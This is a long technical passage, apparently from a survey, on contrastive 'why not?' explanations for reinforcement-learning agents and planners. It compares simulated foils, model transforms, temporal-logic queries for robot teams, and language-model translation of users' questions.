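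The errors can also make a foil look too good. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested learned models that generate videos of two-armed robots, using actions from four control policies. The baseline models often showed a failed grasp as a success. In the researchers' linear fit, a task that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. A user who asked why the robot didn't grasp an object from the left might therefore see a successful grasp that would have failed in reality. The researchers' own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, so better training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

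Action values have the same weakness. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls it *extrapolation error* and warns that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad when there is little data near that state and action. The error can also spread, because many agents learn an action's value partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. If an untried action there is greatly overestimated, that error carries over into the value of the earlier action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is especially dangerous when an agent learns only from stored data, because it never tries the action and so never discovers that the estimate is wrong.

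A designer can reduce these risks by testing the model on runs with random actions that were kept out of the training data. The designer can also train several models and compare their predictions, which are likely to differ where data is scarce, although the models can share the same mistake. When a foil leads to states where the model hasn't been tested, the system should tell the user.

### Showing both outcomes

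COViz uses video to show users what would have happened, instead of describing it. A green car follows the agent's choice, and a red rectangle starting from the same place shows where the car would have gone after the alternative action. In their studies, Amitai and colleagues forced one alternative action and showed the next seven steps. They explain that a shorter clip may end before the difference becomes visible, while later events have more influence on the outcome in a longer clip.

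The system can prepare such a comparison for every state in a recording. To choose which ones to show, Amitai and colleagues compare the agent's value estimates for the two states at the end of the clip. If the estimates differ greatly, the choice probably mattered. This method relies on the agent's own estimates, so it could overlook a serious mistake that they don't reflect.

By default, the foil in COViz is the agent's second-best action, which Amitai and colleagues assume is the most relevant alternative. At the start of the small grid, the foil would be staying put, which has a return of 5.90, compared with 5.31 for going right. A user who wonders why the agent didn't go right would instead watch it wait briefly and then climb the left column. The software has a setting for the alternative action, and Amitai and colleagues mention letting users choose it as future work. This seems like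 a small change, but we don't know from their studies which actions people would choose or whether the videos would answer their questions.

In the larger of their two studies, 115 people had to work out which of two things an agent prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes. One group saw COViz videos, and another saw *reward decomposition*, a bar chart of how much each type of reward contributes to an action's value. A third saw both, and a fourth saw only ordinary clips of the agent.

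| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% |
| COViz videos | 42% |
| Bar charts | 45% |
| Videos and bar charts | 64% |

Combining videos and charts did significantly better than using either alone, and a second study with 49 people found much the same. This makes sense, since a video shows what would happen but not which part of that outcome the agent values. Amitai and colleagues write that videos and charts each beat random guessing. This can only be true if the questionnaire offered more than two answers, because guessing between two would be right half the time. In the second study, 28 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though the combination helped participants most, so user preference is a poor guide to which answer a system should give.

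Alabdulkarim and colleagues put both kinds of information into one sentence. They train an extra model for each source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs, to estimate how strongly that source influences each action. The system then compares these influences along the agent's route and the user's. In one example, the user expects the agent to go up, and the system answers that going up would risk a fall down the stairs.

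Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this with 81 people, who had to predict twice whether an agent would go up or down. Of those who read such explanations, 86% were right both times, compared with 67% of those who saw average action values and 55% of those who got no explanation. Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Participants had no choice of foil, because the maps left just one alternative at the decision point. The researchers also found that the extra models are more prone to error in states that matter less for reaching the goal, because the agent rarely visits those states in training, and a foil may well pass through them.

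### When the system chooses the foil, or the foil wins

A user who asks only "Why up?" leaves the system to pick the foil. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports that large language models don't infer the foil the way people do, and that different models follow different patterns. It concludes that for now users of applications such as chatbots may have to state their foil.

One way to avoid guessing is to cover every reasonable alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does this for agents whose designers write out their goals and plans in a tree. It treats every other option at the same branching point as a valid foil and combines the explanations for all of them. In the small grid, the answer would be that going right wastes two moves and staying put wastes one. Two alternatives are manageable, but with many, the user would have to search the answer for the part they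 care about.

Other systems compute a foil without any question from the user. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several methods that compare an agent's run with an alternative one. According to the survey, two of them, including van der Waa and colleagues' method, build the alternative from the user's question, while others find it with a search algorithm. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, looks for alternatives as close as possible to what the agent did. This would suit actions such as steering, which can vary by any amount. If a user asks why the car didn't turn "more sharply", the system could start with the smallest change that makes a difference and ask whether they meant that.

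Computed alternatives don't necessarily improve understanding. *ACTER* (2024) searches for action sequences that would have prevented a failure. In its user study, people preferred these explanations to simpler ones but were no better at diagnosing and correcting the agent's failures. The researchers also warn that such explanations can give people false confidence.

Sometimes the foil is better than what the agent did. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) forced agents to deviate from their own runs in two standard control problems, Acrobot and LunarLander. Several deviations from runs picked by a common measure of importance did better than the original runs. When the researchers picked runs with their new measure, every deviation did worse, which they present as a sign of a good explanation.

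That is reasonable if the aim is to show an agent at its best. But if a system only explained runs in which every alternative loses, users would never find out about the agent's mistakes. When a user's foil wins in a reliable simulator, the system should tell the user that their suggestion would have worked better in that situation.

### Finding a world in which the agent would agree

A system can also look for a change to the environment that would make the agent act as the user expected, rather than simulate the foil. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a taxi that goes somewhere else first when an observer expects it to drive straight to its passenger. The system lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The system then removes the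 need for fuel and retrains the taxi, which now drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is therefore that the taxi needed to refuel.

The observer's expectation can cover only some of the states the taxi might reach. The system looks for the smallest set of changes that makes the agent's actions match the expectation in every state it covers. The changes can remove a condition that an action requires, remove one of its effects, ignore part of the state, or make an uncertain action always have the same outcome.

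The small grid shows why the user's foil still needs to be precise. If the user asks only why the agent doesn't start by going right, removing either the trap or the wall would make that first step as good as going up, since removing the wall opens a route through the middle. If the user asks why the agent doesn't go right until the edge and then up, only removing the trap works, because that route leads into the trap even without the wall. Even with the trap removed, the two directions tie, so the retrained agent might still go up, and a system that demands an exact match could reject a correct explanation.

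The main drawback is the amount of training. Choosing up to three of 20 possible changes gives 1,350 combinations, even if order doesn't matter. Finkelstein and colleagues trained agents for at least 600,000 episodes in each environment. They save time by starting from the existing policy and by testing several changes together, so that if a whole group makes no difference, the system can skip its members. In one domain, the full search took more than seven times as long as the fastest method. Across the single-agent domains, the fastest method's lowest match with the expected actions was 84%. Boggess and colleagues argue that retraining for every change limits how well the approach scales to teams of agents.

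Finkelstein and colleagues did not put the explanations into words or test the approach with people. Their simulated observers planned perfectly but lacked some information about the environment, such as the fuel requirement, so one of the available changes was likely to explain the gap. A real user may know about the fuel requirement but misjudge the distance, or may want the passenger picked up sooner, and no change to the rules would reveal either.

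*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* pursues a similar idea without retraining the agent for each question. The researchers train a second model on the agent's experience in reverse order, to predict each state from the action taken in it and the state that followed. Given an action the user would have preferred, the system generates a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose it. In a hypothetical example, a robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour. A user who sees this explanation can repaint the pallet, even if they can't change the robot.

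In the researchers' trial, an agent failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The pictures helped least when the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe. In those cases, participants were right 27% of the time with the pictures and 3% without them.

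The researchers chose the alternative actions themselves, picking the ones that would have led to success, so the trial doesn't show how well the method works with foils from users. They had also trained the agents to be brittle so that small changes would make them fail. They acknowledge that the reverse model may predict poorly when a foil involves states very different from those the agent usually explored. A designer could catch some of these errors by giving the generated state to the agent and checking whether it chooses the user's action there.

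Most of these tests took place in small or game-like worlds. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that methods that generate a similar state in which the agent would act differently have also so far been applied only to simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

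## Answering "why not this plan or this order of tasks?"

Someone watching a team of rescue robots is more likely to ask why the team fought the fire before clearing the rubble than why one robot turned left. Either order takes many moves by several robots, and the user has no opinion about most of those moves. The system therefore has to find out whether any sequence of moves fits the order the user proposes, which it can't do by forcing one action for a few steps.

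### A query about three robots

Boggess and colleagues use an example with three robots, a fire, an obstacle and a victim. The system first shows the user a summary of one run by the trained team. In this run, robots II and III put out the fire, then I and II clear the obstacle, and finally I and III rescue the victim.

A user might then ask, "Why don't robots I and II clear the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone?" The query lists only the tasks the user cares about, in order, with the robots that do each one. Rescuing the victim isn't on this list, so it can happen at any point.

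The system translates the query into PCTL*, a temporal logic that includes probabilities. If τ₁ stands for "robots I and II clear the obstacle" and τ₂ for "robot II fights the fire", the formula is:

P>0[F(τ₁ ∧ F τ₂)]

F means "eventually", as in the logic behind ASQ-IT, and P>0 means "with probability above zero". The formula is true if at least one possible run completes τ₁ and then τ₂.

Users could misread two details of a query. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so if one robot cleared an obstacle in the same step as another put out a fire, the run would satisfy a query that puts the obstacle first. The list of robots is also exact. In one of the paper's examples, the user proposes that robot I rescue the victim, and a run in which robot III helps doesn't count. If the user didn't mean that robot I had to work alone, the system would reject their order of tasks because of who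 did the work. An interface could let users choose between "alone" and "with or without help".

### Checking the query against recorded runs

The system records a number of the team's runs and builds a simplified model from them, because it can't get the possible runs directly from a trained policy. Each state in this model shows only which robots have finished which tasks.

| State | Robot I has done | Robot II has done | Robot III has done |
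|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the fire | Nothing | Fire | Fire |
| After the obstacle | Obstacle | Fire, obstacle | Fire |
| After the rescue | Obstacle, victim | Fire, obstacle | Fire, victim |

The system uses positive rewards to detect finished tasks, because the method assumes that robots receive a positive reward only when they complete a task. If designers also rewarded the robots for getting closer to the fire, the system would need another way to detect finished tasks.

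The system estimates the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurs in the recordings. A *model checker*, a program that searches a model exhaustively, then looks for a path that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the system reports that the query is feasible.

This "yes" can be wrong, because a path in the model can combine transitions from different runs. Boggess and colleagues offer a proof that it is always right, but the proof relies on every transition coming from a real decision by the policy, which doesn't guarantee that any run follows the whole path. Suppose the team sometimes starts with the fire and sometimes with the obstacle. Both kinds of run then reach the same state in the model, which doesn't record the order. If the team started with the fire, robots I and III rescue the victim, and if it started with the obstacle, robots II and III do. The model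 therefore contains a path that starts with the obstacle and ends with a rescue by robots I and III, although no run does this.

The proof therefore works only if the team's later choices depend solely on which robots have finished which tasks. A designer can avoid the problem by looking for one complete run that fits the query and showing it to the user.

A correct "yes" may not satisfy the user either. An order counts as feasible even if it occurs in only one run in a thousand, but the user wanted to know why the team doesn't normally follow it. The model already contains estimated probabilities, so the system could add "in about 2% of runs". The system would also have to compare rewards to explain why the order is rare.

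### Searching further before answering "no"

If no recorded path fits the query, one may still exist, so the system runs *guided rollouts* from the most promising states. It scores each state by how many of the query's tasks the team has completed as proposed. If the query begins with robots II and III fighting the fire, the starting state scores 0 and the state after they complete that task scores 1. A state that violates the query scores minus infinity, and the system doesn't search beyond it.

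The system picks the state with the highest score, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest samples. It restores a recorded situation that matches this state, lets the policy run for a limited number of steps and adds the results to the model. After a set number of these rollouts, it checks the formula again.

This helps most when the team often completes the first part of a query but rarely the second. If no recorded run clears the obstacle first, a query that begins with the obstacle gives the search little guidance, because the search can only start from moments before the team has completed any of the query's tasks.

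### Explaining each failure

If the second check also fails, the system explains why and repairs the query one failure at a time. In the paper's main example, the user wants robots I and II to clear the obstacle, then robot I alone to rescue the victim, and then robots II and III to fight the fire.

1. No path completes even the first task. The system compares the states in which the team has just cleared the obstacle with all other states, using the same simplification algorithm as Hayes and Shah. In the matching states, robots II and III have already fought the fire. The system reports that "fighting the fire must be completed before removing the obstacle" and moves the fire to the front of the query.
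2. The first two tasks now succeed, but the rescue fails. The same comparison produces the explanation "Robot I needs Robot III to help rescue the victim", and the system adds robot III to that task.
3. The repaired query matches the team's own plan, so the check succeeds and the system stops.

So the user gets both reasons at once. If no recorded run completes a task, the system reports this, removes the task from the query and continues.

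The words "must" and "needs" go beyond the evidence, though. The system has only compared states that this policy reaches. If the robots always fought the fire first because it was closer, the comparison would produce the same sentence. The comparison supports only the claim "We always fight the fire before clearing the obstacle", which answers "why not?" in the first sense, that the policy doesn't do this. A user who reads "must" may conclude that the environment forbids the other order.

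### How sure is "infeasible"?

Boggess and colleagues claim infeasibility "with high probability" if the system runs enough sufficiently long rollouts, but they don't say how high that probability is. Their experiments used 10 rollouts of at most 50 steps. If 5% of rollouts from the chosen states would follow the user's order, ten independent rollouts would miss it about 60% of the time, and it would take 59 to bring that below 5%. If only 1% would follow it, it would take 299. These figures describe only the extra search, and the earlier recordings also help.

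A missed run can also lead the system to report a false rule. Suppose the team clears the obstacle first in one run out of 200, but the system's data include no such run. The system will explain that the team must put out the fire first, and someone who relies on this will occasionally find robots at the obstacle while the fire is still burning.

A safer answer would be "In 600 runs, we never cleared the obstacle first." A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.5%. Guided rollouts shouldn't count towards n, because they don't show how often something happens from the normal start.

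### How long the check takes

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains with three team sizes each. In each of the twelve settings, they timed one feasible and one infeasible query. The table shows the smallest rescue team and the largest team in each domain.

| Domain | Agents | Tasks | States in the model | Feasible query | Infeasible query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 3 | 28 | 0.8 s | 2.2 s |
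| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Gathering food | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Opening doors with pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

Infeasible queries took longer because they required rollouts and explanations. The larger settings also had more failures to explain, so the times don't isolate the effect of team size. Two minutes is a long wait in a conversation, though retraining a team would take far longer.

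The models stayed small because trained teams repeat the same behaviour. With nine agents and five tasks, the 45 yes-or-no entries allow about 35 trillion combinations, but the model contained only 132. This repetition makes the check fast, but it also leaves the recordings with few examples of the unusual behaviour that foils tend to describe.

### Trying the user's plan in the environment

To find out what the environment allows, a system has to try things that the policy never does. In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, the user supplies a complete sequence of actions and the system runs it in a simulator, which immediately shows whether the plan fails or costs more than the agent's. Explaining the result in the user's own concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", is harder. The system learns to recognise each concept from examples of states where it is true or false.

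When an action fails, any concept that is absent in that state could be the missing precondition. The system takes random walks from states along the two plans and tries the action in many states. If the action works in a state where a concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition.

Suppose a user of the small grid proposes going up once and then right, which leads into the wall. The user's concepts are "in the top row", "in the bottom row" and "clear on the right", and none of them is true in the cell where the move fails. Trying "right" in two other cells is enough to find the reason it fails.

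| Cell | Does "right" work? | Concepts present | Concept ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1, row 3 | Yes | In the top row, clear on the right | In the bottom row |
| Column 1, row 1 (start) | Yes | In the bottom row, clear on the right | In the top row |

Only "clear on the right" remains, so the system answers that the move failed because the way right was not clear. The agent's own runs don't include the second test, so Hayes and Shah's method could only answer "I was not in the top row." Boggess and colleagues adapted the method of Sreedharan and colleagues as a baseline for their user study, but limited its sampling to the policy, so it can no longer separate what the environment requires from what the agent usually does.

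If the system had stopped after the first cell, it might still have given the top row as the reason. If the user had not supplied "clear on the right", the second cell would have ruled out the last concept. The system would then report that its vocabulary is incomplete, which is much better than giving a false reason.

When the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that raise the cost of the plan's actions. It takes the lowest cost it has seen for an action when a concept is present, and reports that the action costs "at least" this much. It uses as few concepts as it can to show that the user's plan costs more. As with a missed run, if the sample doesn't include a cheaper case, a claim such as "at least 500" may be false.

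### Correct explanations with low confidence

Sreedharan and colleagues also calculate how likely each explanation is to be right. In a simplified version with error-free concept recognition, the system starts out 50% sure that a concept is a precondition. It then sees the action succeed n times, always with the concept present. If the concept is present in a share p of all states, its confidence becomes:

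1 / (1 + pⁿ)

With ten successes, this is 99.9% for a concept present half the time, but only 52.5% for one present 99% of the time. The common concept would probably have been there anyway, so its presence provides little evidence.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the confidence was about 50% for three of the four foils and 86% for the fourth, yet all four explanations were correct. The researchers want the system to withhold explanations below a confidence threshold, but a threshold of 60% would have withheld three correct ones. A designer could also check whether any rival concepts remain, since in the least certain case the system had ruled them all out after about 100 samples.

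The researchers created these foils by playing the game themselves. They did the same for variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but collected the Sokoban concepts from students. Six students suggested 25 concepts for one variant, and seven suggested 38 for another. The researchers used 18 of the 25 and 32 of the 38, and the search found the right explanation in every test. This suggests that newcomers can supply a useful vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether they can write a complete plan as a foil.

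In a preference study, 19 of 20 students chose an explanation that named the missing precondition over one that only pointed out the failed action and the state it failed in. For explanations about cost, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based version according to the main results, but 14 of 20 according to the appendix. The discrepancy matters because 14 of 20 would not be significantly more than half at the usual 5% level.

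Another study used a version of Sokoban in which players had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When they broke a rule, they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map. The 23 players who saw preconditions took 44 seconds on average to finish, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw maps. The explanations responded to players' own moves, so they addressed real misunderstandings, although nobody had to put a question into words.

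### Solving the problem again with the user's condition

Krarup and colleagues let users ask about a single change to a plan without working out the rest of it. Their system turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. An automated planner solves the new problem, and the system displays both plans with their differences marked in colour. The system needs a formal model of every action's conditions, effects and duration, and users have to ask their questions in the model's vocabulary.

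In the warehouse example from earlier, pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can unload there, and can't do this while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves. Jerry delivers pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20.0 minutes.

Suppose the user asks, "Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2, rather than after?" The system adds a condition that becomes true when Jerry unloads pallet 2, and Jerry can't unload pallet 1 until that condition is true. In the planner's new solution, which takes 27.5 minutes, Jerry delivers pallet 2 and then Tom delivers pallet 1.

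Delivering pallet 2 first doesn't have to add 7.5 minutes, though the user would probably conclude that it does. Another plan in the same paper also delivers pallet 2 first and takes only 23.5 minutes. The planner found it in response to a different question, about why Tom doesn't load pallet 2. In that plan, Tom delivers pallet 2 and Jerry delivers pallet 1. The constraint in the first question ruled this out because it required Jerry to unload pallet 2 before he could unload pallet 1.

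So if the user cared only about the order of the pallets, the answer gives a delay more than twice the true one. If the user wanted Jerry to deliver both, the new plan doesn't show that either, so they would need to add another constraint. As with the rescue robots, users can specify who does a task without realising that it affects the answer.

The planner may also include a suggested action without using its result. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner had Tom set it up and then never use it. When they required the action to contribute to a goal, the new plan had Tom unload pallet 1 onto shelf 4, pick it up again and continue, and the total time rose to 29.0 minutes.

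Some foils leave no solution. If Tom loads pallet 2 instead of setting up shelf 6, both robots end up holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up. The researchers worked out this clear explanation themselves. Their interface reports only that it obtained no plan.

A failed search does not prove that a foil is impossible. In a test with 840 randomly generated constraints, the planner found no plan for 86 within the time limit, even though the researchers had already replaced any problems that were provably unsolvable. When it found a plan, it usually took about as long as for the original problem. Some constrained plans were better than the originals, so testing a user's suggestion can also reveal an improvement.

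Users can keep adding constraints as they learn more. In a study with 20 volunteers, the ten who saw highlighted differences and costs asked 5.1 questions on average, compared with 3.7 for the ten who saw the two plans without them. The first group was also more satisfied with the explanations. The volunteers chose their own questions from the available forms, but some wanted the system to explain the logic behind an action, which users have to work out themselves when they compare two plans.

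### What carries over to a learned policy

The constraint is easy to transfer. For the rescue robots, a designer could add a marker for whether the team has cleared the obstacle and prevent the robots from fighting the fire until it has. Solving the new problem is harder. A planner can start again in seconds, but a policy that always goes to the fire first may leave the robots standing beside the fire. That would show that the policy can't adapt, not that the user's order is bad.

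To find out how well the user's order could work, the system may have to retrain the agents under the constraint. Finkelstein and colleagues used 600,000 training episodes per environment, so this could take far too long for a conversation. Training also involves chance, so two policies can differ even without a new constraint. Designers should train several policies with the constraint and several without it, then check whether the gap between the groups is larger than the variation within them.

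If the agents have a separate skill for each task, the system could run those skills in the user's order without retraining. A designer could also write a small planning model that covers only the tasks, their durations, their preconditions and the robots they require. The planner should then produce both the original plan and the user's alternative. If the original came from the policy instead, the comparison would mix the effect of the user's change with the difference between a planner and a policy.

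### Choosing a method

| | Boggess and colleagues | Sreedharan and colleagues | Krarup and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user supplies** | Tasks in order, with the agents for each | A full sequence of actions, and concepts with examples | A question about named actions, in one of seven forms |
| **What the system needs** | The policy, a simulator that can restore states, and a signal for finished tasks | A simulator, and a way to recognise each concept | A complete planning model and a planner |
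| **Main cost** | 0.8 to 127 seconds per query in the tests | Collecting concepts and examples, then sampling up to several hundred states per question | Writing the model, then planning again for each question |
| **Sense of "why not?"** | The policy doesn't do this | The environment doesn't permit it, or it costs more | The best plan found with it is worse; if there is no plan, it may be impossible |
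| **Main risk** | Presenting a habit as a requirement | Blaming the wrong concept after too few samples | Testing a narrower suggestion than the user meant |

A designer with a good simulator could combine these methods. For the rescue query, the system would first check whether the team ever clears the obstacle before the fire. If it finds no such run, it would place robots I and II at the obstacle while the fire is burning and have them try to clear the obstacle. If they can't, the system would look for the missing precondition. If they can, the fire doesn't have to come first, and the system would need to compare the rewards of the two orders. None of the three papers tests this combination, but it would let the system replace "the fire must come first" with an answer such as "We could clear the obstacle first, but the rescue would take longer."

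## Accepting free text and checking that it was understood

Most systems that accept free text still contain a restricted query language, but the user no longer sees it. Instead of choosing from a menu, a user could type "the bottom row looks shorter, why not take that?" and a language model could translate the question into a query that a simulator can run.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a language model turns a question about a learned policy into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. A separate program then summarises the matching data using predicates, which an expert can define. The researchers keep these two steps apart for transparency and control. Users can type any question, but the answer can draw only on the database and the predicates.

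### What users gain and lose without menus

Free text spares users from learning the query language and makes follow-up questions easy. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a free-text interface for an automated planner. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but the match and the cooking clash. The parent can ask, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model identifies the type of question and its topic, and conventional planning algorithms find the conflict. The reply is "You'd need to cancel the sports match." In a longer conversation, the user could ask "Can you enforce it?" and the system would work out what "it" meant from the earlier questions.

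Amitai and colleagues plan to add a language model to ASQ-IT, but worry that it might make the system work less well because free text doesn't limit users' queries as the menus do. The system can process every query from the menus. Without those limits, people in their pilot studies gave vague replies, such as a frog that crosses "the fastest". A language model can turn almost any of these replies into a valid query, but it picks one meaning without reporting its choice, so the vagueness no longer causes a visible error.

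An empty text box doesn't show people what they can ask, either. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to come up with questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The system therefore suggests questions, which helps users but gives the designers back some control over what people ask. Researchers studying such a system should count suggested questions separately from those users thought of themselves.

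A reasonable compromise is to accept free text and display the translated query as a fill-in sentence that the user can edit. The user doesn't have to start from the menus, but can still see the bounds and notice when the translation is wrong.

### Five roles and three kinds of foil

*TalkToAgent* goes beyond a fixed list of queries because it can write a new policy as computer code. Its developers tried it on a simulated control problem in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. The agent sets the pumps' voltages to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. The system gives a language model five roles, each with its own instructions:

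- The *coordinator* matches the question to an explanation tool and fills in details such as the time and the action.
- The *coder* writes code when a tool needs it.
- The *evaluator* checks whether the simulated result of that code fits the user's request.
- The *debugger* suggests corrections when the code fails or the evaluator rejects it.
- The *explainer* describes the resulting graphs in a short text.

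Users can propose three kinds of foil.

| Foil | Example from the paper | How the system builds it |
|---|---|---|
| An action held over an interval | "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" | It fixes the voltage for that time |
| A described behaviour | "Why don't we get a more conservative behavior with α=0.3?" | It adjusts the agent's voltages with a formula |
| A new policy | "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" | It writes the policy as code and simulates it |

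For words such as "conservative" and "aggressive", the system uses a smoothing formula:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, bₜ is the new action, and the language model sets α to match the user's word. With α = 1, bₜ equals aₜ. A value between 0 and 1 makes the action change more gradually, and a value above 1 exaggerates each change.

A simplified example with one tank shows the effect. Suppose running the pump at 4 volts keeps the water level constant, and each volt above or below 4 raises or lowers the level by 1 cm per step. The pump is at 4 volts and the level is 10 cm when the target rises to 14 cm.

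| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's voltage | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Voltage with α = 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent's water level (cm) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Water level with α = 0.5 (cm) | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In the first step, the new voltage is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. The agent overshoots the target, while the smoothed version approaches it from below.

For "opposite" behaviour, the system measures each change from the agent's first action instead:

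bₜ = a₀ + α(aₜ − a₀)

With α = −1, a rise from 4 to 6 volts becomes a fall from 4 to 2. The smoothing formula would not work with this α, because if the agent held its voltage steady, the gap between the new voltage and the agent's would double at every step.

The formula also gives "conservative" a fixed meaning. An operator who asks for conservative control may want the tanks to stay well below the overflow point, and this could require a sudden cut in voltage. With α below 1, the pump would respond more slowly, which could make an overflow more likely.

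### The right tool and the right foil

*TalkToAgent* tested its coordinator on 90 questions that its developers generated themselves. There were 20 each about which measurements mattered most to the agent, the outcomes it expected, held actions and described behaviours, and 10 about new policies. The paper's summary of its contributions gives an accuracy of 96.7% with the language model GPT-4.1, which corresponds to 87 of the 90 questions. The detailed results give 97.5% when the instructions included a few labelled examples and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without.

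These figures measure how often the system chose the intended tool, not whether it built the foil the user had in mind. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which the developers had labelled as described behaviours, though they note that the other two kinds of foil could also have handled them. The system can therefore simulate what the user meant even when its choice of tool is counted as an error, and choosing the intended tool doesn't guarantee the right simulation.

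GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of each question with 100% accuracy, including suitable values of α. But some of the published examples state most of these details explicitly. The question about conservative behaviour gives the value of α, and a longer version of the on-off question specifies both voltages for each pump and when to switch between them. Newcomers are unlikely to write such explicit questions.

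The on-off example also shows how much a short question can leave open. In the longer version of the question, each pump responds to the tank with the same number, and this controller does worse than the agent. But the system's analysis indicates that the agent uses pump 1 mainly to correct tank 2, and pump 2 mainly to correct tank 1. An on-off controller with the agent's pairing might do better. Someone who asked only "Why don't we use an on-off controller instead?" would get an answer about whichever controller the coder wrote.

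The developers tested the coder separately on ten questions about new policies. They repeated the test seven times and allowed up to ten attempts at each policy. Adding the debugger significantly reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. The paper calls the remaining failure rate minimal, but its text doesn't give a number.

Success in this test meant that the code ran and the evaluator accepted the result. The evaluator caught some mistakes, such as a policy that didn't keep pump 1 at its maximum whenever the water in tank 1 was low. But the coder and the evaluator use the same language model by default, so they could misinterpret a question in the same way. A stricter test would have the people who wrote the questions check whether each simulated foil was what they meant.

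### One question with two opposite answers

Suppose someone watches the single tank from the example above and asks, "Why didn't you just keep the pump steady?" This could mean that the pump should have stayed at 4 volts, or that the voltage should have changed less abruptly. The next table compares the two meanings by the sum of squared distances from the target over the four steps, so a lower number is better.

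| What happens | Water levels (cm) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | 16, 15, 14, 14 | 5 |
| The pump stays at 4 volts | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64 |
| The voltage changes gradually (α = 0.5) | 13, 14, 14, 14 | 1 |

With the first translation, the system would answer, "Keeping the pump steady would have been much worse, because the water would never have reached the target." With the second, it would answer, "You're right. Steadier pumping would have kept the water closer to the target."

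Both answers are correct about the foil the system simulated. If the user wanted gentler changes but gets the first answer, they will probably give up a good suggestion. Neither a more accurate simulator nor a better explanation of the result would prevent this, because the mistake happened before the simulation started.

### Translating English into temporal logic

Questions about the order of events may need a temporal logic formula, which is harder to produce than a choice of tool. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates natural language into these formulas. In its main test, 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the correct formula. Three general-purpose language models from 2024 scored between 12.9% and 15.4% when given five examples, though newer models may do better.

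Automatic checks caught few of the mistakes. The researchers checked whether each formula was well formed, whether anything could satisfy it, and whether it ruled anything out. Of all the formulas, 86.2% passed. Even if every correct formula passed, about two thirds of those that passed had the wrong meaning, because the checks can't detect a sensible formula that expresses the wrong question.

A short question can still be hard to translate into a formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested language models on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas. The models succeeded less often as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English text predicted success less consistently. For example, "Why don't you ever go back once you've started?" is short, but its formula has to relate several moments to one another.

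Restricting what the model can write helps. *LTLGuard* (2026) forces small language models to follow the grammar of the logic and gives them similar translated examples. This substantially improved the results for every model tested, particularly those that knew least about temporal logic. A restricted query language like ASQ-IT's goes further, because a model would only have to fill in a start, an end and one constraint, and could make far fewer mistakes than if it could write any formula. The low scores above may therefore overstate how often models would fail with a small language, though none of these studies measures how accurately a model can translate newcomers' contrastive questions into one.

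### Letting a model question the simulator

A language model can also run several simulations before it answers, so the result depends less on a single translation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AXIS that does this. The user asks about a vehicle in a driving simulation, and the model investigates with four queries.

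| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| ADD | Puts a new vehicle at a chosen place, with a chosen destination |
| REMOVE | Takes a vehicle out of the simulation |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out chosen manoeuvres from a given time |
| WHAT | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

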